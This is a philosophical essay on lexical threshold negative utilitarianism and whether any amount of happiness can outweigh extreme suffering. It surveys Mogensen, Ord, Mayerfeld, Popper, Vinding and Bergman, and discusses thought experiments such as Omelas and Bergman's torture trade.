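# Can Any Amount of Happiness Outweigh Extreme Suffering? Lexical Thresholds and the Value of Vast Futures

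## What does it mean to say that some suffering cannot be outweighed?

The lexical-threshold view in moral philosophy holds that suffering beyond a certain level is so bad that no amount of happiness, for however many people, can make up for it in the overall value of an outcome. The best-known version is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU), one of several positions called "negative utilitarianism" because they give suffering more importance than happiness. Buddhist and Epicurean writers had long given suffering a special place, but the modern discussion owes most to Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and to R. N. Smart's 1958 reply. Smart named negative utilitarianism and objected that anyone who aimed only to minimise suffering ought to eliminate humanity painlessly if they could. LTNU is more careful than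 the position Smart attacked, but it faces a version of the same objection.

In one possible future, trillions of people live long lives full of love, discovery and delight, while one person lives in unbroken agony, as bad as the worst torture. Nobody's happiness depends on her pain, and nobody inflicted it. Is this future better overall than one in which none of these people ever lives? If happiness and suffering can simply be added together, it clearly is. But if lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) is true, it is not better, and adding trillions more happy people would not make it so.

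### Welfare and the total view

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022), which gives the most exact statement of LTNU, works with the welfare of whole lives. Each life has a welfare level, and these levels are ordered from worst to best. The zero level separates lives that are worth living from those below it that are not. A life just below zero is a barely bad life, and a life far enough below zero to pass the threshold, wherever that lies, is a tortured life.

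Not everyone accepts a zero level of this kind. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, think that lives are either flawed or flawless, and that nothing is better than a flawless life. For them, the question whether happiness can outweigh torture hardly arises, because happiness has no positive value. The dispute over LTNU is therefore mainly between people who agree that happiness is good but disagree about which suffering it can outweigh.

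An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The simplest one for populations is the total view, or "totalism". In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel describes it as the view that one distribution of welfare is better than another just in case it contains the greater sum. (Nebel also uses the phrase "lexical-threshold view", but for a theory of how to add up welfare that is distinct from LTNU.) Suppose each happy life counts for +50 and the tortured life for −1,000,000. Then 20,000 happy lives bring the total back to zero, and one more makes the future good on balance. If the tortured life counts for minus a billion, it takes 20 million happy lives to reach zero. Whatever finite number represents the torture, some number of happy lives offsets it, meaning that they make up for the torture in the value of the whole.

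Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, imagine a scientist who can cure the common cold only through experiments that cause the subject horrendous suffering. Each person spared a cold gains very little and would have had a good life anyway. The total view implies that, with enough such people, the experiment makes the world better. Arrhenius and Bykvist find this implication intolerable, and they attribute it to ranking worlds by total welfare, which leaves out who bears the burdens and who gets the gains.

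### The kinds of negative utilitarianism

Responses to such cases range from giving suffering a little more weight to giving it all the weight, and the label "negative utilitarianism" covers them all. The usual classification comes from a critic, the philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Why I'm not a negative utilitarian* (2013) distinguished four positions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* reprints his definitions but disputes nearly all the conclusions he draws from them.

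On *absolute* negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Ord imagines a utopia that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its people with mild pleasures like muzak and potatoes but no suffering. An absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent between the two outcomes. The Center replies that Ord's words "threat" and "loss" suggest a hurt that the example rules out, since nobody in the reduced world minds. On *lexical* negative utilitarianism, happiness counts too, but preventing any suffering, however slight, matters more than any amount of happiness. On this view, it would be right to reduce the whole utopia to muzak and potatoes to spare one inhabitant the prick of a rose thorn.

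*Lexical threshold* negative utilitarianism holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering past a certain point. Below that point, according to the EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* entry, enough happiness can outweigh it. On this view, a utopia could outweigh the prick of a thorn but not a lifetime of torture.

*Weak* negative utilitarianism gives suffering more weight by a finite factor. If suffering counts a hundredfold, the tortured life at −1,000,000 becomes −100,000,000, and offsetting it takes two million happy lives at +50 instead of 20,000. A future with one such life and a trillion happy ones would be bad on balance only if the factor were more than fifty million, and if it were only slightly above that, ten times as many happy lives would make the future good again. So however large the finite factor, weak negative utilitarianism, like the total view, implies that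 enough happy lives can outweigh one tortured life.

Some writers are hard to classify. The Center lists Jamie Mayerfeld, a leading defender of the moral priority of suffering, among those with views similar to the weak view, whereas Mogensen cites him for the idea that certain cases support the threshold.

LTNU is similar to what Arrhenius and Bykvist call level negativism, the view that only suffering below some level of welfare matters. Level negativism implies that two worlds without extreme suffering are equally good, even if every pain in one is milder than the matching pain in the other. LTNU does not imply this, because ordinary pains and pleasures still count when extreme suffering doesn't settle the comparison.

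### LTNU stated exactly

Mogensen's definition runs as follows. There is some extremely low level of lifetime welfare, L-tortured, such that for every population X, and every population Y that contains only lives worth living:

X ≻ X + Y + [L-tortured]

The sign ≻ means "is morally better than", the plus sign joins groups of people, and the square brackets stand for exactly one person at the level inside them. The formula means that, whoever else exists, adding nobody is better than adding one tortured life along with any number of good lives, however good they are.

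The meaning of LTNU depends mostly on the order of its clauses. Someone who holds the total view can agree that for every set of good lives there is *some* possible life bad enough to outweigh it, provided that lives can get worse without limit. Making that life worse eventually turns the sum negative. LTNU requires a single fixed level at which a life is bad enough to outweigh every set of good lives, however large.

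The definition's implications also depend on the background population X. If X is empty, the definition implies the verdict on the opening case, that having no people at all is better than having trillions of happy people and one tortured person. If X is everyone who has lived so far, it implies a verdict on whether humanity's future makes history as a whole better or worse. The definition holds the lives of the people in X fixed, so by itself it doesn't cover a catastrophe that would cut short the lives of people now alive.

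Mogensen also defines a weaker version, on which there is some number of tortured lives, perhaps very large, that no quantity of good lives can offset. He does not say where the threshold lies in either version. He does not endorse LTNU, but he derives it from premises that look much milder.

### A ranking with pairs of numbers

The word "lexical" comes from the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "bad" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow. Arrhenius and Bykvist give the general rule that, of two lists of values, the better one has the higher number at the first place where they differ. To apply this rule here, we can describe each future by a pair of numbers. The first records extreme suffering, with −1 for each tortured life, and the second is the sum of everything else, including ordinary pains.

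| Future | Pair | Lexical rank | Sum, if a tortured life counts for −1,000,000 | Rank by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest: a small population, decent lives, no torture | (0, 1,000) | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Empty: nobody lives | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Vast: trillions of happy lives and one tortured life | (−1, 1,000,000,000,000) | 3 | 999,999,000,000 | 1 |

Modest ranks above Empty because they tie on the first number and Modest's happiness gives it a higher second number. Vast ranks below both on the first number, so it would still come last if its second number were a trillion trillion instead of a trillion. Even a future containing only barely bad lives, at (0, −1,000,000), ranks above Vast. LTNU as Mogensen defines it does not imply this last ranking, because it compares tortured lives only with good ones. He describes it as a fragment of an axiology, and ranking futures by these pairs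 is one way to complete it.

The pairs also show that a believer in the threshold doesn't need infinite numbers. Ord charges that such a person must regard some suffering as "infinitely worse" than slightly milder suffering. Simon Knutsson, quoted by the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that this is an extra step, because one can claim that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things without claiming that it is infinitely many times as bad. In the table, the torture has the finite value −1, in a column that no amount of happiness can change.

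Without that last condition, lexical priority would not rule out outweighing extreme suffering. Mogensen describes another theory, lexical total utilitarianism, which also gives each life a pair of numbers, the first for what is deep and important in it, such as autonomy or meaningfulness, and the second for more trivial goods and bads. In this theory the first number can be positive. An excellent life at (2, 0) more than offsets a tortured life at (−1, 0), and a future full of excellent lives is very good. Someone can therefore reject LTNU while accepting lexical priority, and even while believing that one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. To do so, she must hold that the best human lives are the kind of thing that can offset the worst.

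One can also reach the verdict on the opening case with ordinary single numbers. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a critical post on the EA Forum, quotes Knutsson's suggestion that the value of happiness might grow more and more slowly as its amount increases. Suppose that all the happiness in the world can never add more than 100 points, and that one tortured life takes away 150. Then no amount of happiness offsets it. But the simplest version of this view puts a ceiling on happiness and none on suffering, so no amount of happiness could offset 101 small pains of one point each either. This version therefore does not capture the idea that torture in particular is special.

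### Three claims behind the word "veto"

People who say that no flourishing future can outweigh one tortured life may mean any of three things, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for another.

The mildest reading is that the suffering makes the future less good than it could have been, which nearly everyone accepts. On the total view, a vast future would be a million points better without its one tortured person, and someone who feels that her agony spoils that future may be responding only to this difference.

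LTNU implies a much stronger claim, that the future is worse than no such future. This is the claim that deserves the name "veto". In the mild claim, the comparison is only with a better version of the same future.

The remaining claim, that it would be wrong to bring the future about, concerns action, and an axiology implies nothing about action without a further principle. Arrhenius and Bykvist explicitly adopt the principle that an action is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences. Even then, whether it is wrong to bring about a future that is worse than nothing depends on the options. If nobody can choose "no future", a future that falls under the veto may still be the best one available, and the right one to aim for. Mogensen leaves the principle out. He points to recent work by Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick on reasons to conserve humanity that do not depend on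 how populations are ranked, so one could accept LTNU and still think that we ought to keep humanity going.

Knutsson and Vinding describe a 1979 principle of Ragnar Ohlsson's that forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this would mean someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. One can also accept this rule about what we may do while believing that a world in which it is broken would be better overall. Knutsson and Vinding themselves combine a claim about value with one about what to do when they write that severe suffering would make an outcome "overall bad and morally worth preventing", whatever goods it contains. They have reasons for both claims, but a reader who agrees only that the outcome is worth preventing has not yet accepted that the suffering makes it bad overall.

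### Moments or whole lives, one person or several

So far the threshold has applied to whole lives, but it could apply to stretches of experience instead. Suppose a regime tortures a woman for a month and she then lives sixty good years. If her life as a whole is worth living, she is not below Mogensen's threshold, and her month of torture counts toward the second number of the pair along with everything else in her life. If the threshold applies to stretches of experience, that month alone adds −1 to the first number. A future in which no whole life falls below the threshold could still contain millions of such months.

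Another question is whose happiness offsets the suffering. Popper thought that pain could not be outweighed by pleasure, "and especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Many people who object to trades between persons accept that a person's own later joys can make up for her earlier miseries. Arrhenius and Bykvist disagree, and imagine a medicine that makes adult life just noticeably happier at every moment but has to be taken daily in childhood, when it causes suffering so great that it ruins the childhood completely. They reject the medicine for the same reason they reject the cure for colds.

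Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, takes the opposite view of trades within a life. He doubts that any one threshold could hold for everybody, because people differ so much in what they can recover from. Some Holocaust survivors fell into deep depression, while others found a new purpose in documenting what had happened to them. He finds it implausible for a theory to override their judgments of their own lives. He finds a threshold easier to defend when one person's suffering is weighed against other people's happiness, but he applies it only to suffering that nothing else in the victim's life has compensated for.

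LTNU in Mogensen's form is at the cautious end of these views. It concerns only lives that are terrible as a whole, and it denies only that other people's good lives can offset them. Anyone who believes that no good can make up for a single moment of extreme agony must also accept LTNU, since a tortured life contains many such moments. But LTNU does not imply that stronger belief, so it would take a separate argument to show that the woman's month of torture, in a life with sixty good years, counts against the future in the same way.

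## What did Mayerfeld claim, and how do other versions differ?

Later defenders of the threshold often cite the American political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, who set out his position in an article, *The Moral Asymmetry of Happiness and Suffering* (1996), and a book, *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). He begins where Mogensen's LTNU stops, with what happiness can make up for within one person's life. It is less clear than these citations suggest that he accepts the threshold.

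### What Mayerfeld means by suffering

Mayerfeld defines suffering as feeling bad overall at a given moment. Vinding (2020) adopts the same definition in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* and points out that a pang of sorrow within an otherwise pleasant experience does not count as suffering. On this definition, nobody can suffer and be happy at the same moment.

The definition of suffering affects which everyday trades are relevant. Ord observes that people go to the gym and sprint for the bus for later enjoyment, and takes this as evidence against every form of negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replies that a healthy person running for a bus doesn't usually feel bad on the whole, in which case she has not traded suffering for happiness.

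Mayerfeld (1999) thinks that suffering is objectively bad and that we can measure it and compare it between people, though never easily. Even in a universe without purpose, he writes, we would be blind not to see that suffering ought not to arise and that its badness obliges us to prevent it. He calls the duty to relieve suffering "prima facie", meaning that it binds us unless a weightier consideration overrides it. He extends the duty to animals, so factory farming would have to end, and we would have at least some reason to rescue wild animals from natural hardships and from each other.

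Mayerfeld is not a utilitarian. He denies that happiness and suffering are all that matters in morality, or even in how well a life goes. He can therefore reply to Smart's objection about painless extinction, and the Center for Reducing Suffering cites him among writers who give priority to suffering but also hold other values that would forbid destroying the world.

### Three cases inside one life

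Suffering might count for more than happiness in how good a life is for the person living it, in how good the world is, or in what we have a duty to do. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) separates these three claims and finds all of them in Mayerfeld. Mayerfeld's central claim, that "suffering is more bad than happiness is good", is about how good the world is, but Mayerfeld argues for it from cases about what is good for one person.

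Mayerfeld asks the reader to imagine an episode of very intense suffering and an episode of equally intense happiness. He thinks that if they last the same time, the happiness does not make up for the suffering. To do so, it would have to last much longer or be much more intense.

Next, suppose chemists invent a drug, free of side effects, that produces pleasure as intense as the pain anaesthesia prevents. If happiness and suffering were symmetrical, we should consider the drug as important a discovery as anaesthesia. To avoid comparing different people, we can imagine one patient who could have anaesthesia on one occasion or the pleasure drug on another. Mayerfeld thinks the anaesthesia is clearly more important to the patient.

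The last case concerns Epicurus, who taught that death does not harm us because we are no longer there when it comes. Some people can accept this and feel calm about the happiness they will miss. But the same reasoning implies that death is no benefit to someone who has only agony ahead, and hardly anyone can accept that calmly. Mayerfeld concludes that we can become indifferent to losing future happiness but not to future suffering.

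The Epicurean case seems to me the weakest of the three. Samuel Scheffler, whom Mathison quotes, imagines an Epicurean torturer who refuses to kill his victim because death is nothing to her. Scheffler finds this reasoning preposterous, but adds that Epicurus's consolation to people who fear death then looks just as bad. If he is right, the case is evidence that Epicurus was wrong about death, but not much evidence about whether happiness matters less than suffering.

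Mathison accepts Mayerfeld's conclusion but raises a difficulty for the other two cases. He argues that torture has no positive counterpart, because human pain can be more intense than human pleasure. When we try to imagine happiness as intense as extreme pain, we probably imagine something milder, so we may be comparing a great deal of pain with a moderate amount of joy. Someone who holds the total view can accept all this, since it concerns only how bad pain can get.

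### How far Mayerfeld goes

Nothing in these cases requires a threshold. In the two-episode case, Mayerfeld allows that a much longer period of happiness could balance even very intense pain in the same life. His view that the moral importance of pain grows faster than its intensity doesn't produce a threshold either. Suppose, for example, that an hour of happiness counts for its intensity and an hour of pain counts for its intensity squared. It then takes two hours of equally intense happiness to offset an hour of pain at intensity 2, ten hours at intensity 10, and a thousand hours at intensity 1,000. The hours of happiness needed rise without limit as the pain gets worse, but the number is finite for any given pain. Ord's definition of weak negative utilitarianism explicitly covers weightings like this, which probably explains why the Center lists Mayerfeld under that heading.

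He goes further in what he calls the strong asymmetry, that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one". Mathison quotes this sentence from page 148 of the book, and it is the closest Mayerfeld comes to LTNU. Taken literally, though, it implies only that outweighing such torture would take a very large amount of happiness, and the bliss of billions might be enough. But "millions" probably comes from the thought experiment Mayerfeld is discussing, in which William James imagines that millions can be happy only if one lost soul is tormented, so he may not have meant the number as a limit. The word "justify" is also ambiguous, since it could concern the value of the outcome or what we may accept for the sake of it. Mogensen reports that Mayerfeld has the same intuition about James's case when the victim's suffering is no longer a means to the others' happiness, which suggests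 that he has the outcome in mind.

The pages that later writers cite for lexical priority come some thirty pages after this sentence and seem to make a different comparison. In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) takes Mayerfeld to hold on pages 179–180 that extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration has priority over any amount of *mild suffering*. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* cites pages 178–179 for a similar claim about extreme suffering and mild headaches. But Vinding's *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering* (2020) cites the same two pages for the view that the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else, including happiness.

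The narrower reading of Mayerfeld is safer. Someone can believe that a day of torture is worse than any number of headaches and still believe that enough happiness makes up for it. Mogensen needs a further premise, about happiness and barely bad lives, to get from a claim like the one about headaches to LTNU. In these passages, Mayerfeld treats the worst suffering as worse than any amount of trivial suffering, and he denies that the happiness of millions can justify one person's lifelong torture. The passages don't show that he thinks no number of happy people could justify it.

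Mayerfeld allows long happiness to balance an intense episode of suffering within a life, but he doesn't allow millions of happy lives to balance one tortured life. These positions seem to be in tension, and part of the explanation may be that trades between people are harder to justify. Mathison describes a case by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve in which a healthy young woman will soon develop either a slight impairment, which makes it hard to walk more than two kilometres, or a very severe one, which keeps her in bed most of the time. She must choose now between a treatment that would remove the slight impairment and one that would only ease the severe one. People in surveys are roughly indifferent between the two. But if half of a large group will get each impairment, people strongly prefer to help the worse-off half, and would treat one severely impaired person before a few hundred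 with the slight impairment. So the priority we give to the worst off can be much stronger between people than within a life.

### Popper and Wolf: no threshold

Popper's remark that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure comes from a note to chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. There he objects that the formula "Maximize pleasure" treats pain as a negative quantity of pleasure on one continuous scale. He argues that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He would replace the goal of the greatest happiness with a demand for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

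Ord and the Center for Reducing Suffering disagree about what Popper used this for. Ord says Popper meant it, in answer to Smart, as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. The Center replies that the three principles appear elsewhere, in a note to chapter 5, where Popper calls them "the most important principles of humanitarian and equalitarian ethics". It also quotes him as calling the fight against suffering a duty, and caring for other people's happiness a privilege that we should limit to our close friends. I think the Center is right that Popper did not limit the duty to governments. But most of the passages it quotes concern what a society should put on its agenda, and Popper does not rank whole futures as better or worse in any of them.

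Popper also draws no line between mild and extreme pain. He rules out trades "especially" between people, so his remark also covers trades within one life. He allows that happiness is worth pursuing but wants to leave it mainly to private initiative.

The philosopher Clark Wolf applied a similar idea to population policy. Knutsson quotes him as holding that population choices should aim "to minimize suffering and deprivation". In Vinding's account, Wolf gives happiness a positive value of its own but denies that happiness and suffering are opposites in the sense that one could cancel the other. That denial isn't limited to trades between people, so it seems to cover trades within a life too. The Center classes Wolf's view as lexical negative utilitarianism, the kind without a threshold. If so, headaches could be enough to veto a vast future, even one without torture. Wolf's principle guides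 choices as well as ranking outcomes, but like Mayerfeld he adds other values that would forbid destroying the world.

According to Vinding, Richard Ryder and Stevan Harnad deny only that one person's pleasures can outweigh another's pains. They think a person's pleasures can outweigh her own pains. Schopenhauer, by contrast, held that his present well-being could not undo even his own earlier sufferings.

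### Writers who single out extreme suffering

Brian Tomasik coined the term "suffering-focused ethics" for views that give special priority to reducing suffering. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, contains an imaginary dialogue on whether we can turn pain into pleasure by flipping the sign of each of its components, so that the urge to escape becomes the urge to continue and the thought "This is awful!" becomes "This is wonderful!". The opponent of symmetry answers that hormones and physiology don't flip so easily. Whichever side is right, Tomasik thinks that no amount of happiness cancels out extreme torture, because the two are not comparable and preventing the torture takes priority. The Center lists him as a lexical-threshold theorist, which means that happiness counts in his view and can offset milder suffering. Because he gives special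 authority to what the sufferer herself would accept, his claim applies within one life.

The Center puts Jonathan Leighton in the same group, citing the ninth chapter of his 2011 book, which it also cites for the comparison between extreme suffering and mild headaches. If the classification is right, Leighton accepts that happiness has value and can offset lesser pains, but this doesn't settle what he would say about a person's own later joys.

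Lukas Gloor has written about more than one way to justify giving priority to suffering. Vinding cites Gloor's 2016 essay *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* for lexical views, the idea that the value of happiness levels off, and the idea that ethics is about solving problems. In *Tranquilism* (2017), Gloor presents a view that Vinding calls Epicurean, on which the value of happiness lies chiefly in the absence of anything bad. If that is correct, happiness cannot offset any suffering, mild or extreme, within a life or between lives. This theory of value is more radical than LTNU.

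Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian. He now puts reducing extreme suffering above every other aim, but he holds that one can think happiness is intrinsically good without thinking it justifies more extreme suffering. A chapter of his *Suffering-Focused Ethics* argues that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so also causes suffering, and that argument is about trades between people. Elsewhere he appeals to sufferers who find their state unbearable and impossible to outweigh, which also bears on trades within a life.

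Vinding moves from a claim about value to a claim about duty by attacking the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Few of us would accept a hundred dollars if it meant that someone suffered an hour of the worst torture. Most of us would see declining to pay a hundred dollars to prevent the same hour as a different matter. But the outcomes are practically identical, and Vinding concludes that we underestimate our obligation to prevent torture. Readers who think inflicting harm is worse than allowing it will resist this step, even if they agree with him about value. His main practical claim, that reducing suffering deserves foremost priority, is weaker than his view that we should minimise extreme suffering, and he says readers can accept the practical claim without accepting that view.

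Aaron Bergman, who defended the view in 2025, stays closest to ordinary utilitarianism. He keeps five of its claims: that the rightness of acts depends on their consequences, that only pleasure and suffering matter, that everyone's count equally, that we should add them up, and that more is better. But he rejects the assumption that every pleasure and every pain has a place on a single number line, so he holds that happiness has value and can offset ordinary suffering, but not the worst suffering. In his central thought experiment, one being lives through everybody's life in turn and considers trading extreme torture for later bliss, so he intends the threshold to apply within a life. Because he judges acts by their consequences, his claim about value is also a claim about duty, though he denies that it makes extinction good.

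| | Does happiness have value of its own? | Can it offset lesser suffering? | Does the claim cover trades within one life? | Value or duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayerfeld | Yes | Yes, at a rising price | Yes, but long happiness can balance an intense episode | Both |
| Popper | Yes, mainly a private concern | No | Yes, though "especially" between people | Mainly duty and policy |
| Wolf | Yes | No | Apparently | Both, for population choices |
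| Tomasik | Yes | Yes | Yes | Priority in what to prevent |
| Gloor (*Tranquilism*) | No, or only as freedom from what is bad | No | Yes | Value |
| Vinding | He leaves room for it | Not between people | Yes, for unbearable suffering | Both |
| Bergman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |

Bergman's position is the clearest case of LTNU as Ord defines it. Ord's definition, unlike Mogensen's, includes the principle that we should bring about the best outcome.

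### How much support do such views have among philosophers?

Ord wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, negative utilitarianism "has never been supported by any mainstream philosopher, living or dead". Knutsson replied with a list of philosophers. Arrhenius and Bykvist call themselves members of the negative utilitarian family, and J. W. N. Watkins described himself as a "sort of negative utilitarian". Thomas Metzinger proposed that we should minimise the suffering of all conscious beings whenever we can, though he admitted that nobody could give a conclusive argument for this. Joseph Mendola wants us to improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world. The list also includes Wolf and the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius.

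The list is enough to refute "never". Knutsson also suspects that Ord conflated two questions. Philosophers who dismiss negative utilitarianism usually mean the absolute view, as Smart did, but Ord's essay also argues against the weak one, which may be quite popular. James Griffin thought that Popper "answered for the majority" when he denied that happiness and suffering are symmetrical. Mathison adds that G. E. Moore thought pain a far worse evil than pleasure is a good, and that C. D. Broad leaned the same way. Henry Sidgwick held that pleasure and pain are symmetrical, but according to Mathison he gave no argument.

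The Center for Reducing Suffering goes further and says that belief in some asymmetry seems more common among academic philosophers than belief in strict symmetry. This may well be true, but the Center supports it with names rather than a survey. It would also be weak evidence for the threshold, because most of the philosophers on these lists hold other views. Moore and Broad only compare pain with pleasure in general, and Wolf's view has no threshold.

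Of the philosophers Knutsson names, Hedenius comes closest. He gave weight to both happiness and suffering, and thought some evils were so bad that he could not see how any amount of good could outweigh them. Knutsson relies mainly on a text from 1955, and notes that Hedenius doesn't seem to have left a final version of the theory. Hedenius also valued things other than well-being, so even he was not strictly a negative utilitarian.

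## What do thought experiments and surveys show?

Most people who believe in a threshold probably came to do so by imagining a case. They picture one person's agony alongside everyone else's joy and find that they cannot accept this, however much joy there is. How much we can learn from this reaction about the value of outcomes depends on what causes it.

### The child, the lost soul and the city

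In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother Alyosha to imagine that he is designing human destiny. He can make everyone happy and at peace in the end, but only by torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says that he would not agree to be the architect on those terms.

In an 1891 essay, William James imagined a utopia in which millions stay permanently happy on condition that one person, far away from everyone else, lives a life of lonely torture. He thought we might be tempted to accept this happiness, but would see at once that enjoying it would be hideous if we had knowingly agreed to the bargain.

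James inspired Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the best known of the three cases. Omelas is a city of "boundless and generous contentment". In a room under one of its buildings sits a starved child, naked and covered in sores. If anyone rescued the child, the city's prosperity and delight would vanish the same day. The citizens all learn this eventually, and most accept it, but now and then one leaves the city alone and never comes back.

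Many readers hope that they would walk away too. This doesn't necessarily show that they accept LTNU, or that they think no amount of delight makes up for what the child goes through. They may instead object to torturing someone, as Alyosha does, or to enjoying the benefits of the torture, as James does.

### Using the child, or leaving her to suffer

Mogensen thinks the city wrongs the child by using an innocent person as a means to everyone else's benefit, and that this is why readers sympathise with the people who leave. Someone can believe that nobody may do this, whatever the benefits, and have no opinion about whether Omelas is better than an empty plain. His explanation also fits the decision to leave. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it makes much more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to improve the world.

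We can test his explanation by changing what the torture achieves. Suppose that Alyosha could save a hundred children from being tortured to death by torturing one child to death himself. One such death is a better outcome than a hundred, and a believer in the threshold should agree. Yet many people who would refuse Ivan's offer would refuse this one too, so their refusal doesn't come from a ranking of outcomes. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, make a similar point about pushing one person off a footbridge to save five. People may think this wrong while agreeing that the outcome in which only one suffers is better.

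Mogensen then changes Le Guin's story so that nobody uses the child. She lives in a far-off country, and the joy of Omelas doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would require destroying the city. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's joy is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. But Mayerfeld's intuition about the lost soul reportedly survives a similar change. James had already placed his victim far away, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The two philosophers disagree about a case in which nobody benefits from the pain, and they can't settle it by repeating their intuitions.

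Vinding raises two objections to this argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. The first is that the suffering of the child in Omelas is nowhere near the worst possible, so a defender of LTNU can set the threshold well beyond anything she endures. This protects LTNU from Mogensen's variant, but it also means that the original story no longer supports LTNU. If the child's suffering falls short of the threshold, LTNU allows that enough delight could offset it, and readers who feel that no amount would be enough are reacting to something other than suffering past the threshold.

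Vinding's other objection is that Mogensen's variant involves destroying a city. One can think it terrible to destroy a happy city without thinking that happy lives offset a tortured one, and we may also be biased towards leaving things as they are. He would rather imagine that nobody exists and ask whether it would be better to create the child and the city together. This objection seems right, and Mogensen's variant has the same flaw he complains of himself, since it also mixes the value of an outcome with the ethics of an act. Vinding's version is close to the case of the trillions of happy people and the one in unbroken agony. It isolates the question of value, but it lacks the details that make Le Guin's story so affecting, and people may have no firm reaction to it.

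### Bergman's torture trade

Bergman avoids the problem of using people by making the victim and the beneficiary the same person. He imagines an ideal egoist who reasons without error and knows exactly what every experience would feel like. She cares only about her own pleasure and suffering, in proportion to how good or bad they are. She will live through every life in whatever outcome she chooses. For a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and suffering, the outcome that is best for her is therefore the best overall.

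In one thought experiment, an egoist is offered seventy years of the worst conceivable torture followed by any amount of bliss, even enough to last until the heat death of the universe. Bergman says he would refuse, and thinks he would still refuse if he were ideally rational. He also imagines accepting, getting through the torture, and then saying that it had been a terrible mistake. He considers this evidence for the threshold but not proof.

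The test has an advantage over Omelas because the egoist consents, nobody exploits her, and she gets all the benefits herself. If trades between people are harder to justify than trades within a life, the set-up also makes offsetting easier to defend. So if the egoist would still refuse, that is a strong reason to think that other people's bliss could not offset the torture either.

One reader who commented on Bergman's essay thought that she should accept, and argued that our own reluctance is a poor guide. Suppose it seems equally clear that ten billion years of bliss can't outweigh seventy years of torture and that 10^100 years can't either. Then we can't tell whether no amount of bliss is enough, or whether some amount is enough and we can't feel the difference between such large numbers. Psychologists call this inability scope insensitivity. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment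 in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

Suppose, for example, that a year of torture is as bad as a trillion years of bliss are good. Seventy trillion years of bliss would then make up for the seventy years of torture. Someone would be right to turn down ten billion years, but couldn't tell from refusing that a large enough offer would be worth taking.

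Bergman anticipates that some people will put their refusal down to bias and say that the ideal egoist would accept. He replies that they must then believe the bias survives in a set-up designed to remove it. But the set-up removes bias only from the egoist, not from the people predicting her choice. They have never experienced a thousand years of bliss, so they have to extrapolate from falling in love and good holidays. Bergman also points out that people in comfort are bad at remembering or describing extreme pain. We may therefore be underestimating the torture as well, and it is hard to say which mistake is larger.

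Commenters also suggested changes to the case. More people might accept the torture if it lasted seventy minutes instead of seventy years, although the length should make no difference if intensity alone puts suffering past the threshold. Bergman admits he doesn't know what the egoist would say about a microsecond of torture. Others might accept the torture if they could give the bliss to other people afterwards. If so, part of the reluctance concerns what people would take on for their own sake, not how good the outcome is. Bergman answers that the case is informative precisely because self-interest makes people take it seriously.

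Another problem with the imagined look back is that the answer depends on when we ask. In an online discussion of the survey by Caviola and colleagues, one writer describes an extreme-sports enthusiast who has a terrible accident. In agony, he wishes he had never been born, but he returns to the sport once the memory has faded. The writer concludes that we need not accept the later self's judgement. But his judgement during the agony is partial too, since someone in severe pain can hardly appreciate future pleasures. Another participant prefers to rely on choices that people make repeatedly and with experience of both sides, such as going through labour or taking painful and dangerous jobs. These choices suggest that people trade serious pain for other goods, though none of them involves seventy years of torture.

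### Did evolution skew our judgement?

If natural selection gave us a stronger reaction to pain than to pleasure, our refusals may reflect our evolutionary history rather than the value of what we are offered. Carl Shulman's 2012 essay is the usual reference for this argument. He observes that the pain of a deadly injury may well exceed the pleasure of an orgasm, because an animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from one sex act. But he sees no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures, which could make a life satisfying on balance even if it also contained great pains. Future minds might have such pleasures even if we can't.

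In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding largely accepts the biology. He points out that a single death was always a serious loss, whereas a powerful ancestor with dozens of children, who might be said to have gained more than a dead one lost, needed continual effort to succeed. He is more doubtful about the psychology, because animals may pursue food and mates to relieve a craving rather than to reach a state that is good in itself. If so, extreme pain may have no counterpart in pleasure.

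His main reply is that equal intensity would not imply equal moral importance. He argues that suffering is urgent in a way the absence of happiness is not, since people who don't exist have no need to be happy. But this argument, like Gloor's tranquilism, supports a much stronger position than LTNU. Anyone who thinks that happiness is good in itself, and that enough of it can make up for ordinary pains, has already rejected it.

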